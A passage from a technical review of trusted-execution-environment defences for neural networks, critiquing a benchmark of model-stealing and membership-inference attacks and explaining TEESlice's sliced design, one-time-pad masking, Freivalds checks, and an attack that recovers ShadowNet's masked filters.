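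ResNet34 also did better on CIFAR-100 (17.22%) than on CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and the attacker had the same query limit. A shortage of information in the labels can't easily explain this, so it seems more likely that the training went wrong.

The learning rate is one possible cause. If the attacker's training also began at 0.1, as the preprint's description suggests, the first large steps could have erased much of what the public model had learned in pretraining, before the surrogate could benefit from it. That would hurt the black-box attacker most, but it could also explain some of the failed attacks on exposed models.

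On UTKFace, the five black-box accuracies all lie between 45.41% and 48.62%, even though the architectures are very different. Each surrogate may be giving nearly every face the most common label, which would explain the narrow range. This is a guess, because the preprint does not report the class sizes.

The benchmark also contains something close to a repeat of the black-box experiment. Zhang and colleagues attacked models protected by TEESlice, which exposes only public weights. In one version of this test, the surrogate had the same architecture as the original victim. That attacker had a public model and labels, exactly like the black-box attacker, and the main difference was that the labels came from the TEESlice version of the victim. Most of the results ought to be similar, but some are far apart:

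| Model and data set | Black-box baseline | Near-repeat |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 15.41% | 7.78% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 12.07% | 26.45% |
| ResNet34, STL10 | 20.77% | 42.02% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 10.90% | 22.09% |

The second figure is higher in 15 of the 20 combinations. Across all 20, it ranges from about half to slightly more than twice the baseline. Some difference is natural because the two victims were not identical, but a factor of two in either direction suggests that the floor is very noisy.

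The choice of public model also mattered. Against the TEESlice version of VGG16 on CIFAR-100, a VGG16 surrogate reached 6.38% and a ResNet18 surrogate reached 18.44%. A black-box attacker can try several public models and keep the best copy, but the benchmark's baseline uses only the public model that matches the victim.

The benchmark's black-box attacker started from a pre-trained model, a detail that many of the papers Oliynyk and colleagues examined omit. But pre-training helps only if later training preserves what the model learned, and the baseline results give little sign that it did. A better-tuned attacker might have settled the matter, but the journal version keeps the same black-box accuracies.

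A higher floor would affect the two measures of damage differently. The table below uses ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 under DarkneTZ again, with the attack fixed at 70.11% and the no-shield result at 81.63%. The first two floors are measured, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Black-box accuracy | Relative accuracy, DarkneTZ | Relative accuracy, no shield | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
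| 7.78% (near-repeat) | 9.01 | 10.49 | 84% |
| 15.41% (benchmark) | 4.55 | 5.30 | 83% |
| 40% (hypothetical) | 1.75 | 2.04 | 72% |
| 60% (hypothetical) | 1.17 | 1.36 | 47% |

The noise between the two measured floors nearly doubles the relative accuracy but barely changes the share of the gap. The ratios of around 4 are therefore a poor guide to the size of the damage, and the share is much steadier as long as the true floor is fairly low. If a competent attacker could reach 60% with labels and a public model alone, even the share would fall a great deal. But this calculation probably exaggerates the drop, because better training would presumably improve the attack on the exposed layers too.

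The top of the scale is more reliable, but not exact. The no-shield attacker is supposed to use the victim unchanged, so the two should have the same accuracy. But for ResNet18 on UTKFace, the victim scored 86.97% in one table and the no-shield copy scored 90.78% in another. In the rest of the 12 main combinations, the two differ by at most 2.3 percentage points.

The attacker's copy of ResNet18 classified 70% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 80% for the victim model, and that result doesn't depend on any baseline. The black-box baseline is needed to judge how much of the attacker's success comes from the exposed layers. If a better black-box attacker could do nearly as well, DarkneTZ would come closer to its stated aim of matching full shielding, but full shielding would protect the model much less than its designers assumed.

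## How much of the model would have to be shielded

Some enclaves in the benchmark's first experiment held very little of the model, such as DarkneTZ's single layer or Magnitude's 1% of the weights. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether shielding more would fix these schemes. They repeated the attacks while increasing the enclave's share from nothing to the whole network.

### Searching for the cheapest safe split

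They treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Let C be a configuration, such as "shield the last three layers", Risk(C) the success of an attack against it, and Cost(C) the amount of computation it puts in the enclave. The best configuration is then

C* = the C with the smallest Cost(C) for which |Risk(C) − Risk(black-box)| < Δ

C* is the split that shields the least of the model while keeping the attacker's result within a tolerance Δ of the result against a fully shielded model. For model stealing, the attacker's result, Risk(C), is the accuracy of the stolen copy.

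The cost is the percentage of the network's floating-point operations (its individual multiplications and additions) that run in the enclave. Suppose a convolution layer has c_in input channels and c_out output channels, filters k values wide and k high, and an output of h by w positions. Then

operations = 2 × c_in × k² × h × w × c_out

Each output value needs c_in × k² multiplications and about as many additions, hence the factor of 2, and there are h × w × c_out output values. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 channels in and out, and a 32 × 32 output takes about 75 million operations. A final layer that connects 512 inputs to ten classes takes 2 × 512 × 10 = 10,240. Shielding only the last layer, as DarkneTZ does in the benchmark, therefore puts very little computation in the enclave, while every convolution layer added to it requires much more.

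Zhang and colleagues count operations because enclave hardware varies too much to time every model and configuration on every design. To check this substitute, they timed three of the schemes (deep layers, shallow layers and largest weights) on Occlum, a platform for running software inside SGX enclaves. They ran each configuration ten times on three models, and latency always rose with the share of operations in the enclave. This supports using the count to rank the configurations of one scheme, but it doesn't show that latency is proportional to the share. The count also leaves out the time spent moving data between enclave and GPU.

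For deep and shallow shielding, the search added one convolution layer at a time to the enclave, or one residual block (a short group of layers) at a time in the ResNets. For Magnitude, it covered 0, 1, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of the weights. For SOTER, it covered 0, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of the layers. The search excluded ShadowNet because it has no such setting.

### The price of stopping model theft

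The table shows the average share of operations that each scheme needs in the enclave. The figures for 12 combinations of model and data set come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for 20 come from the journal version by Li and colleagues. The fourth column is a count from the journal version's individual results.

| What the enclave holds | Stealing, 12 combinations | Stealing, 20 combinations | Cases out of 20 that need the whole model | Membership inference, 12 combinations | Membership inference, 20 combinations |
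|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 82.13% | 82.73% | 12 | 16.51% | 20.97% |
| Shallow layers | 94.88% | 93.50% | 17 | 68.46% | 71.30% |
| Largest weights | 90.60% | 82.18% | 9 | 56.05% | 53.21% |
| Random intermediate layers | 95.42% | 97.02% | 17 | 42.28% | 45.98% |

A configuration with the whole model in the enclave passes automatically, because it is the black-box baseline. In 55 of the 80 searches for a defence against theft, no configuration with less of the model in the enclave passed.

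Even the cheapest average in the 12 main combinations would save an owner little time. Zhang and colleagues put computation in the enclave at about 30 times slower than on the GPU. If the whole network takes 30 units of time in the enclave, a split with 82.13% of the operations there takes about

0.8213 × 30 + 0.1787 × 1 ≈ 24.8 units

That is 17% less than full shielding, before counting data transfers. A saving this small hardly justifies building a partition.

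### Why membership inference needs less shielding

By the same calculation, a model with 16.51% of its operations in the enclave would run about five times as fast as a fully shielded one. Shielding deep layers at that level reduced the main membership attack to about the level of guessing. DarkneTZ's approach was therefore at least partly right for the threat it was designed to counter, although shielding only one layer was too little. For AlexNet, the enclave had to hold the last convolution layer and everything after it, which together make up 15.78% of the operations, on all four data sets.

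The two attacks probably differ because they rely on different properties of the exposed layers. A thief needs a network that works. Any group of layers already adapted to the victim's task reduces what the surrogate has to learn from a few hundred labels, so exposed layers can be useful almost anywhere in the network. Membership inference relies on the network's extra confidence on examples it has memorised. That signal is more fragile because the attacker's replacements for the hidden layers have memorised nothing about the private images.

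On CIFAR-10 and STL10, hiding AlexNet's first three convolution layers also stopped the attack, although the last two convolution layers and the classifier remained exposed. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the memorised information sits in the last layers. The confidence signal may depend on most of the original network being intact, so that replacing a large enough section at either end would destroy it.

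The low figure also depends on how one measures the leak. Zhang and colleagues ran a second membership attack that uses gradients, and deep-layer shielding stopped it with an average of 15% of operations shielded over the 20 combinations. But they also compared the accuracy and confidence of the attacker's copy on the victim's training images with those on new images. Deep-layer shielding has to cover 83% of operations on average to remove the difference in accuracy, and 95% to remove the difference in confidence. A copy can thus retain traces of the private images that neither attack exploits but a better one might, so 16.51% is best read as the share of operations that must be shielded to stop one particular attack.

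### Why one setting does not fit every model

The averages conceal large differences between models and data sets. This table gives the share of operations that deep-layer shielding needs in order to stop model stealing:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 39.44% | 39.44% |
| ResNet18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.46% |
| ResNet34 | 80.01% | 100% | 100% | 37.47% |
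| VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.23% |
| VGG19 | 75.79% | 100% | 100% | 75.79% |

AlexNet needs 39.44% of its operations in the enclave on STL10 but 100% on CIFAR-10, although both data sets contain ten classes of everyday objects and animals. An owner who tested AlexNet on STL10 and then applied the same share to ResNet18 would leave the new model vulnerable, because even 85.48% failed the test for ResNet18 on STL10. The owner would get no warning of the mistake, since an under-protected model works just as well for its users.

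Li and colleagues point out that the results differ even between two sizes of one architecture. Protecting a face classifier by hiding its largest weights requires running 61.48% of operations in the enclave for ResNet18 but only 5.22% for ResNet34.

The best configurations follow some patterns within each shielding scheme, so Zhang and colleagues go a little too far in calling their locations random. With deep-layer shielding, models trained on CIFAR-100 always need to be fully shielded and those trained on UTKFace never do. When the largest weights are shielded instead, STL10 models always need full shielding and CIFAR-100 models never do. These patterns don't carry over from one scheme to the next, and five architectures are too few to trust them for a sixth. Shielding the whole model is the only fixed rule that would have passed every test.

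An owner could instead run the search for each product. Zhang and colleagues think this would take far too much computation because there are so many combinations of model and data set. That is a fair objection to testing every combination, but a company with one model would need only a few dozen training runs on a few hundred images each, which seems manageable. A bigger problem is that a successful search shows only that the chosen split resists the attack the owner tried. The owner would also have to repeat the search whenever the model changed.

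### How strict was the test?

The search settings were widely spaced, so the percentages are upper limits on what each scheme needed. For AlexNet, the deep-layer settings put 15.78, 39.44, 57.19, 90.06 or 100% of operations in the enclave. A result of 39.44% means that 15.78% failed and 39.44% passed, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between the two. Similarly, the true threshold for the 100% result on CIFAR-10 could be 91%.

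The tolerance, Δ, matters more, but neither paper gives its value. With Magnitude's recommended 1% of weights in the enclave, the attack on ResNet34 with CIFAR-10 ended 2.24 percentage points above the black-box result. The search still selected a configuration with higher overhead, so Δ was presumably smaller than 2.24 points.

That is a very strict limit, because the baseline for this same model and data set moved by 14 points when the black-box experiment was nearly repeated. A gap of two or three points is weak evidence of whether the exposed weights helped the attacker. TEESlice would also have failed a limit of 2.24 points in eight of the 12 main combinations, although Zhang and colleagues describe its protection as equal to the black-box level.

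VGG19 shows how this could inflate the results. The configurations tested on it included one with 99.52% of operations in the enclave, which exposes only the very start of the network. Even that configuration failed on CIFAR-100 and STL10. The first layer of an image classifier mostly detects simple features such as edges, which a public model also detects, so exposing it probably gave the thief little help. Noise in the black-box baseline seems a more likely explanation.

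Some of the 100% results therefore probably overstate how much shielding is needed. An owner willing to let the attacker reach, say, ten points above the floor might manage with a smaller enclave, but the published averages don't show how much smaller. The evidence also covers only five image classifiers, tested almost entirely on small pictures, and four simple ways of choosing what to hide. The search did not test later designs, which choose weights by their measured importance.

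### Splitting after training

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to the order in which the schemes do things. All five first fine-tune a public model on private data and only then decide which parts to hide. In its simplest form, each step of fine-tuning changes a weight w as follows:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate and L is the model's error on a batch of private examples. When the developer fine-tunes the whole network, this update applies to the weights of every layer. The private data have therefore influenced the weights on both sides of any split the owner later chooses, and moving the boundary changes only how many of those weights are exposed.

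In the introduction to their paper, they say that private information is likely to spread through the whole model, but in the later section on TEESlice's design they claim that all the weights contain private information after training. The two experiments support the first claim better. Attacks succeeded when the exposed layers were at the input end (DarkneTZ), at the output end (Serdab) or scattered through the network (SOTER), so useful information was evidently not confined to one region.

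But a weight changed by private data may not reveal anything useful. Some changes may be tiny, or may matter only in combination with weights the attacker cannot see. The membership results suggest this, since fine-tuning had altered every layer, yet hiding a sixth of the computation was often enough to defeat the attack. The search never compared an exposed layer before and after fine-tuning with everything else held constant, which would have measured how much private training added to the leak.

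The case for splitting the model before training doesn't depend on settling this question. A split made after training can only be tested against known attacks, but Schlögl and Böhme's argument for exposing only frozen public weights also holds for attacks not yet invented. TEESlice is based on the same reasoning and runs an average of 4.95% of operations in the enclave.

The approach has since spread to larger models, which developers often adapt by freezing the public weights and training small added blocks called LoRA adapters. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe keeping all the privately trained adapters in the enclave as a common defence, and try to reduce the communication delay it causes.

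## TEESlice: keeping every privately trained weight in the enclave

Like eNNclave, TEESlice never lets private data change a weight that the GPU holds. Zhang and colleagues leave the weights of a public network (the backbone) unchanged and attach small new blocks (the private slices) that learn everything the model needs from the private data. The backbone and slices together form the hybrid model. The owner trains the slices before shipping the product, and the customer's enclave only runs them.

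eNNclave's private layers all come at the end of the network, where they can only reinterpret what the public layers have extracted. TEESlice attaches slices at many depths, so a slice can adjust the signal before the next public layer processes it.

### Attaching slices to the backbone

Number the backbone's layers L₁, L₂ and so on. The slice A₂₄ takes the output of L₂ and contributes to the input of L₄. Zhang and colleagues attach a slice between two layers whenever they are less than three apart, so most layers receive one slice from the layer just before them and another from the layer before that. A four-layer backbone gets five slices: A₁₂, A₂₃, A₃₄, A₁₃ and A₂₄. If the contributions are simply added together, then

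input to L₄ = output of L₃ + α₃₄ × A₃₄(output of L₃) + α₂₄ × A₂₄(output of L₂)

Each α is an importance scalar, a single number that multiplies its slice's entire output. A slice with an α near 0 has almost no effect on the prediction. The owner trains the scalars and the slices together, using a loss that penalises both wrong answers and complexity.

In the resulting densely sliced model, each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it connects to, so with two slices per layer they add up to about a ninth of the backbone. Zhang and colleagues consider this too large for an enclave. They estimate that enclaves are 30 times slower than GPUs, so if computation scales with size, running the slices in the enclave would take more than three times as long as running the whole backbone on the GPU.

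Much of this design comes from *NetTailor* (2019), a training framework that combined a public backbone with small added blocks and importance scalars. Zhang and colleagues also took their default backbone, ResNet18, from it. NetTailor was not meant to keep a model secret. It produces many slices and does not protect the data that would pass between an enclave and a GPU, so TEESlice adds further pruning and encryption.

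The experiments use ResNet18 as the backbone whatever the victim's original architecture, so the protected version of an AlexNet classifier is a ResNet18 with slices. Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of backbone does not affect security. This seems right for the weights, but the choice can still affect accuracy because some backbones are more capable than others.

### Pruning the slices

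The pruning algorithm needs a target, so the owner also trains an ordinary, unprotected model on the private data and measures its accuracy. The hybrid model may lose at most 1% of that accuracy:

tolerated accuracy = (1 − 0.01) × accuracy of the ordinary model

The owner then follows these steps:

1. Remove every slice whose importance scalar is below 0.05.
2. Measure the hybrid model's accuracy. If it is above the tolerated level, save the model and remove the n slices with the smallest scalars. Otherwise, remove nothing.
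3. Train the remaining slices further and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Deploy the last model saved.

In an invented example, the ordinary model is right 80% of the time, so the tolerated accuracy is 79.2%. The five slices of a four-layer backbone have scalars of 0.62, 0.41, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03, and n is 1. Step 1 removes the slice whose scalar is 0.03. For simplicity, the other scalars stay the same during retraining, although in practice they would change.

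| Round | Slices left | Accuracy | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80.1% | Saves the model, removes the slice with 0.09, retrains |
| 2 | 3 | 78.9% | Retrains without removing anything |
| 3 | 3 | 79.6% | Saves the model, removes the slice with 0.18, retrains |
| 4 | 2 | 76.5% | Retrains without removing anything |
| 5 | 2 | 77.8% | Retrains and stops |

The owner deploys the three-slice model from round 3. Retraining in round 2 made this possible by giving the remaining slices the time they needed to compensate for the removed slice.

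The 1% tolerance is better understood as a target than a guarantee, because five of the 20 hybrid models in the journal version by Li and colleagues fall below the accuracy it allows. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the ordinary model scored 79.94%, which sets the limit at 79.14%, but the hybrid scored 76.79%. The algorithm as printed should never return such a model, so either the experiments departed from it or the pruning step measured accuracy on different images from those in the final test.

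Zhang and colleagues trained the densely sliced model and the pruned model for half as long each as the ordinary model. If the owner has to train the ordinary model first to set the target, the total training time is still longer than for an unprotected product.

This search is much easier than finding a safe split in the older schemes, because the owner does not have to attack the model after every change. Removing a slice reduces the enclave's work without moving any private weight to the GPU. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, the tolerance, the number of rounds and the other settings affect only speed, not secrecy.

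That is true of the weights, but the private data also influence which slices survive. An attacker who learned which ones did could perhaps infer how the private task differs from the public one. In their main attack on TEESlice models, Zhang and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the attacker knows the positions and structure of all the slices.

### From input to label

On the customer's device, the GPU holds the backbone's linear layers, such as convolutions. The enclave holds the private slices and the backbone's non-linear layers.

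To run one backbone layer, the enclave masks the layer's input and sends it to the GPU. The GPU applies the public weights and returns the result. The enclave removes the mask, applies the non-linear step, runs any slices that start or end at this point, and combines their outputs with the backbone's. It then masks the sum and sends it to the GPU for the next layer. After the last layer, only the predicted label leaves the enclave.

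As in Magnitude and ShadowNet, the non-linear layers stay in the enclave because the mask does not work for a ReLU. Suppose the true value is −3 and the mask is 10. The GPU would compute ReLU(−3 + 10) = 7, and subtracting ReLU(10) = 10 would give −3 instead of the correct ReLU(−3) = 0.

### Why hiding the slices is not enough

Without masks, the attacker could recover the slices by solving linear equations, as with any shielded convolution whose traffic is readable. They choose the input image and know every backbone weight, so they can calculate the first slice's input. They could also read the combined values that the enclave sends to the GPU for the next layer, and subtract the backbone's contribution to get the slice's output.

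Suppose a slice has two unknown weights, a and b, and computes a weighted sum of its two inputs. The attacker observes that inputs (1, 2) produce 8 and that inputs (3, 1) produce 9:

a + 2b = 8

3a + b = 9

The only solution is a = 2 and b = 3. A real slice has far more weights, so the attacker needs more observations, but they can run as many images as they like. Once they know the first slice, they can calculate the inputs to later ones and solve for those slices in turn.

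Solving equations like this works for a linear slice. Li and colleagues point out that if the enclave runs several layers in a row with non-linear steps between them, the attacker can train a copy of the whole segment on the observed inputs and outputs. Each observation is a long list of exact numbers, which gives the attacker far more information than a single label such as "cat". Unmasked traffic would therefore remove most of the protection the enclave provides, even though no private weight ever left it.

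### The one-time pad

Zhang and colleagues hide the traffic with a one-time pad, following *Slalom* (2018). The enclave first rounds each value to one of 256 levels, so that it fits into eight bits. It then adds a secret random number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number p, called the modulus. For an input h and a mask r, the GPU receives

masked input = (h + r) mod p

Let g be the linear layer that the GPU computes. Because g is linear, g(h + r) = g(h) + g(r), and the enclave can recover the true output by subtracting g(r):

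g(h) = (g(masked input) − g(r)) mod p

For example, a layer has two inputs, (3, 5), and one output. The public weights are (2, 4), the modulus is 101 and the mask is (90, 40). The correct output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

- The enclave sends (3 + 90, 5 + 40) = (93, 45).
- The GPU computes 93 × 2 + 45 × 4 = 366, which leaves a remainder of 63.
- The mask alone gives 90 × 2 + 40 × 4 = 340, which leaves a remainder of 37.
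- The enclave subtracts and gets 63 − 37 = 26.

The attacker sees 93 but cannot tell that the input was 3. For each possible input from 0 to 100, exactly one mask produces 93, and every mask is equally likely. This requires a fresh mask each time, as Zhang and colleagues specify. Either the model's owner or the enclave must calculate the mask's contribution, 37 in the example, before the prediction starts, so this does not slow down the prediction.

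### How large the modulus must be

Both papers state that decryption works as long as p is greater than 2⁸. Such a p can represent an eight-bit input, but the enclave has to recover the layer's output, which can be much larger.

For example, with the same weights (2, 4) and the inputs (200, 250), which both fit into eight bits, the correct output is 200 × 2 + 250 × 4 = 1,400. The prime 257 satisfies the published condition, but 1,400 leaves a remainder of 115 when divided by 257. The enclave would get 115 and could not detect that the output should have been 1,400.

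The modulus must therefore exceed the number of different values the output can take, including negative ones, since the enclave has to reserve some of the remainders for those. With a modulus of 101, for instance, −14 comes back as 87, and the enclave must convert it back to −14.

A realistic example is a convolution with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels, where each output is a sum of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 products. If the inputs go up to 255 and the weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, the output can range from about −18.7 million to 18.7 million. The modulus would have to be above 37 million to be safe in every case. Actual outputs are usually much smaller because positive and negative products cancel, so a smaller modulus might work most of the time.

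The published derivation also leaves out the last reduction modulo p, which matters whenever adding the mask takes a value past p. If the first mask in the earlier example were 99 instead of 90, the GPU would receive (1, 45) and compute 182. Subtracting the mask's contribution of 358 gives −176, which must then be reduced modulo 101 to get the correct result, 26.

These mistakes are probably in the write-up and not in the software. Zhang and colleagues do call for "a large prime", and their prototype reuses code from Slalom. A modulus that is too small would also corrupt the owner's predictions without exposing the masked inputs to the attacker.

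### Checking the GPU's results

The mask hides a value but does not stop an attacker from changing it. In the worked example, an attacker who controls the GPU could return 68 instead of 63. The enclave would subtract 37 and continue with 31 instead of 26. The attacker would have increased the hidden value by 5 without knowing what it was.

Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can use such changes to probe the enclave. The attacker would alter a GPU result slightly, observe how the enclave's output changes, and repeat this until they had inferred what the enclave does. With masks in place, the attacker can read only the output label, so each probe reveals little, but an attacker who owns the device can make a great many probes.

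One defence is to send the GPU the same calculation twice and compare the answers. By itself, this fails against an attacker who recognises the repeated input and makes the same change both times. A fresh mask prevents this by making the two inputs look different, but the GPU still has to do the work twice.

TEESlice instead uses a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Let W be the layer's table of weights, h the input and z the output that the GPU claims is correct. Before the prediction, the enclave picks a secret list of random numbers, s, and calculates t = Ws. When z arrives, it checks whether

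z · s = h · t

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If z is correct, both sides equal h · Ws.

Suppose the layer from the earlier example has a second output with weights (1, 3). For the inputs (3, 5), the correct outputs are 26 and 18. With s = (7, 2), the enclave prepares

t = (2 × 7 + 1 × 2, 4 × 7 + 3 × 2) = (16, 34)

The left side is 26 × 7 + 18 × 2 = 218, and the right side is 3 × 16 + 5 × 34 = 218. If the GPU returns (27, 18), the left side becomes 225 and the enclave detects the error.

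The wrong outputs (28, 11) would also pass, because their errors, +2 and −7, cancel when multiplied by 7 and 2, leaving the total at 218. An attacker would have to know s to choose errors that cancel. If s is random and the enclave does the arithmetic modulo p, a given error passes with probability 1 in p, which is negligible when p is in the millions.

The test also requires little computation. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs requires 262,144 multiplications, while checking its result requires only 1,024 once t is ready. Zhang and colleagues propose running the test periodically on all the linear layers. An altered result could therefore go undetected between tests, but an attacker who needs many alterations would probably be caught.

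### Adapters as slices in language models

Zhang and colleagues suggested that the same approach would suit large language models, and Li and colleagues developed a version for them. It uses LoRA adapters as the private slices. Each adapter consists of two thin matrices beside a frozen public weight matrix W. For an input x,

output = Wx + U(Dx)

The matrix D reduces the input from d numbers to r numbers, where r is much smaller than d, and U expands the result back to d numbers. If d is 768 and r is 4, W has 589,824 weights and the adapter has 6,144, or 96 times fewer. LoRA was designed to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, but it also separates public from private weights in the way TEESlice requires. The GPU can hold W while the enclave holds U and D.

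The pruning works as before, except that Li and colleagues rank each adapter by the sum of the absolute values of its weights, because they found the importance scalars difficult to train in these larger networks. The owner repeatedly removes the adapters with the smallest sums and retrains the rest, again with a tolerance of 1%.

This sum is a crude measure of importance, because an adapter's effect depends on the product of its two matrices. If U and D were single numbers, both equal to 2, their product and sum would both be 4. If they were 8 and 0.5, the product would still be 4 but the sum would be 8.5, so the algorithm would rank two adapters with the same effect differently. A poor ranking could leave more adapters in the enclave than necessary, but it wouldn't expose any of them, and the accuracy check would catch the removal of one that mattered.

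Li and colleagues tested this pruning method on vision transformers, which have the same basic structure as language models but classify images. The smaller models started with 24 adapters and the larger ones with 48, all with r = 4.

### The problem with attention

The one-time pad does not efficiently protect attention, a step in transformers. For each word or image patch, the network calculates a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to determine how much each word or patch should draw on the values of the others. Both factors in this multiplication depend on the user's input, whereas in a convolution one factor is a fixed weight that the owner knows in advance.

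Suppose the enclave masks a query q with r and a key k with t. The GPU then computes

(q + r)(k + t) = qk + qt + rk + rt

To get qk, the enclave must subtract the other three terms. It can prepare rt in advance, but qt and rk depend on the new input. Each takes as much work to compute as qk, so removing the masks would take the enclave twice as much work as doing the multiplication without the GPU.

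Li and colleagues propose replacing some of the attention steps with linear attention, which joins the query and key together and multiplies them by a trained matrix. One factor is then fixed again, and the pad works. Linear attention is less accurate, and they expect that using it everywhere would considerably harm the model. They therefore let training decide where to use it, by mixing the two kinds in each layer:

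output = β × ordinary attention + (1 − β) × linear attention

The training loss includes the sum of all the β values, so training favours linear attention where possible. After training, the owner switches the layers with a small β entirely to linear attention. The layers with a large β keep ordinary attention, which presumably has to run inside the enclave.

Linear attention may break TEESlice's rule of keeping every privately trained weight in the enclave, because it adds new trained matrices that the design sends to the GPU. The pad hides the data that the GPU multiplies by these matrices, but not the matrices. Li and colleagues do not specify which data the owner should train these matrices on. If the owner uses the private data, the GPU will hold privately trained weights, as in the older schemes. The owner could avoid this by training the new matrices on public data and freezing them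 before training the adapters.

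## Recovering disguised weights: ShadowNet and ArrowMatch

TEESlice is designed to keep every private weight off the GPU. ShadowNet and several defences for language models instead give the GPU most or all of the privately trained weights, disguised in a way that only the enclave can undo. *MirageNet* (2026), a later defence, presents this approach as the prevailing solution, although its examples include DarkneTZ and Slalom, which do not disguise weights.

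The main attraction is speed. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *ShadowNet* that linear layers account for about 99% of the running time of MobileNets, a family of image classifiers for phones. These layers can also be too big for an enclave. On the development board they used, programs in the enclave had 14 MB of memory, while AlexNet takes up 242 MB.

When the weights are disguised, the GPU still does most of the multiplication and the enclave only corrects the results. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a common size in small language models, needs 768 × 768 = 589,824 multiplications to process one word. If the disguise only multiplied each output by a secret number, the enclave could undo it with 768 divisions.

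The gain was smaller in practice. On the board's main processor, ShadowNet increased processing time by 22% for AlexNet and 63% for MobileNets. Using the GPU made the protected models slightly slower still, partly because work had to move back and forth between the GPU and the enclave.

### Scaling, shuffling and masking

Each column of a layer's weight matrix holds the weights that produce one output. In a convolution layer, a filter plays the same role. Suppose that the input is (1, 2) and the two columns are (3, 1) and (2, 5), so the correct outputs are 5 and 12. The schemes combine three kinds of disguise:

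- Scaling multiplies each column by a secret number. With multipliers 2 and 0.5, the GPU holds (6, 2) and (1, 2.5) and returns 10 and 6. The enclave divides by the multipliers to get 5 and 12.
- Permutation shuffles the columns. The GPU returns 12 and 5, and the enclave puts them back in order.
- An additive mask is a secret column that the owner adds to a real one. With the mask (7, −3), the first column becomes (10, −2) and the GPU returns 6. The mask alone would give 1 × 7 + 2 × (−3) = 1, so the enclave subtracts 1 and gets 5.

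Write W for the weight matrix, D for the multipliers, F for the masks and Π for the shuffle. A scheme that uses all three gives the GPU

exposed weights = (WD + F)Π

For an input X, the enclave puts the GPU's outputs back in order, subtracts XF and divides by the multipliers to get XW.

The enclave can undo the scaling and the shuffle with one small step per output, but removing the masks takes more work. If every column had its own secret mask, calculating the masks' outputs, XF, would take the enclave as much work as the original layer. ShadowNet avoids this by having the GPU calculate XF too, so the GPU must also hold the masks.

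### Subtracting the masks from ShadowNet

ShadowNet hides its masks among the disguised filters. The expansion ratio is the number of filters on the GPU divided by the number of real ones, and it is 1.2 in both ShadowNet's original design and the benchmark. A layer with 10 filters becomes one with 12, two of which are masks. Each real filter gets one of the two masks, chosen at random, so each mask is used for five filters on average.

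Zhang and colleagues attack this masking by subtracting every exposed filter from every other. If two filters contain the same mask, it cancels. The attacker can recognise a cancellation by the low variance of the difference, because the masks' values vary far more than real weights do. Their implementation counts a variance below 0.01 as a success.

Suppose each filter has only two weights. The real filters are w₁ = (0.08, −0.02) and w₂ = (0.01, 0.05), and both have the mask f = (3, −5). A second mask is g = (−4, 2). The GPU holds (3.08, −5.02), (3.01, −4.95), (3, −5) and (−4, 2), and the attacker does not know which is which.

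| Subtraction | Result | Variance | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁ + f) − f | (0.08, −0.02) | 0.0025 | The filter w₁ |
| (w₁ + f) − (w₂ + f) | (0.07, −0.07) | 0.0049 | The difference between two filters |
| (w₁ + f) − g | (7.08, −7.02) | 49.7 | A filter and two masks |

In the layer with ten filters, the 12 exposed filters form 66 pairs. If each mask covers exactly five filters, 30 pairs share a mask. Ten of those yield a real filter, and the other 20 yield a difference between two filters. Zhang and colleagues write that the attacker can easily discard the differences, but do not explain how. Within each group of filters that share a mask, the attacker could treat each member as the mask in turn, subtract it from the others, and keep the choice whose results look most like the public model's filters.

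The attacker then restores the order by matching each recovered filter to the nearest public filter. If the first public filter is (0.02, 0.04) and the second is (0.07, −0.03), the recovered filter (0.08, −0.02) is 0.085 away from the first and 0.014 away from the second, so the attacker puts it second. This comparison put more than 95% of the filters in their correct positions, before the usual training on queried labels.

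Using more masks would not have prevented this. With an expansion ratio of 2, every filter could have its own mask, but the GPU would still hold that mask somewhere in the layer, and subtracting it would reveal the filter.

### Which version of ShadowNet was it?

In their overview, Zhang and colleagues list ShadowNet as a 2023 conference paper, but they cite the 2020 preprint and describe a scheme with only masks and a shuffle. In a later version of the preprint, Sun and colleagues also scale each filter w by a secret number d before adding the mask f, so the GPU holds dw + f. The 95% figure therefore comes from a weaker scheme that lacks this scaling.

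The multiplier would not stop an attacker from removing the masks, because subtracting f from dw + f leaves dw. The attacker might need a different variance threshold if d were large. Restoring the filters' order would be harder, since a filter scaled to three times its original length may lie closer to the wrong public filter than to the right one. The attacker can avoid this problem by comparing only the filters' directions.

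Sun and colleagues conjecture that an attacker with the disguised weights can do little better than a black-box attacker. They argue this partly by counting the numbers the attacker would have to learn. In their example, a block with 64 filters has 1,984 trainable numbers. An attacker who reuses the disguised filters must learn how the enclave corrects their outputs, which raises the count to 5,120. But the larger count assumes that any exposed filter could contribute to any output. The enclave's actual correction uses only three numbers per filter: the position of the disguised filter, the position of its mask, and d. That is 192 numbers for the whole layer, and subtracting pairs helps the attacker find most of them without any training.

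They also ran an experiment that Li and colleagues leave out of their summary, which lists only black-box stealing. The attacker copied the disguised filters into a new network, froze them and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10. This network performed worse than one with random frozen filters. This is good evidence that the filters are useless in their disguised form, but the attacker never tried to remove the disguise.

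### How ArrowMatch compares directions

In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues turned the comparison of directions into ArrowMatch, a general attack on disguised language models. Ziqi Zhang, the first author of the 2024 benchmark, is the corresponding author of this paper, so the two attacks do not come from independent teams.

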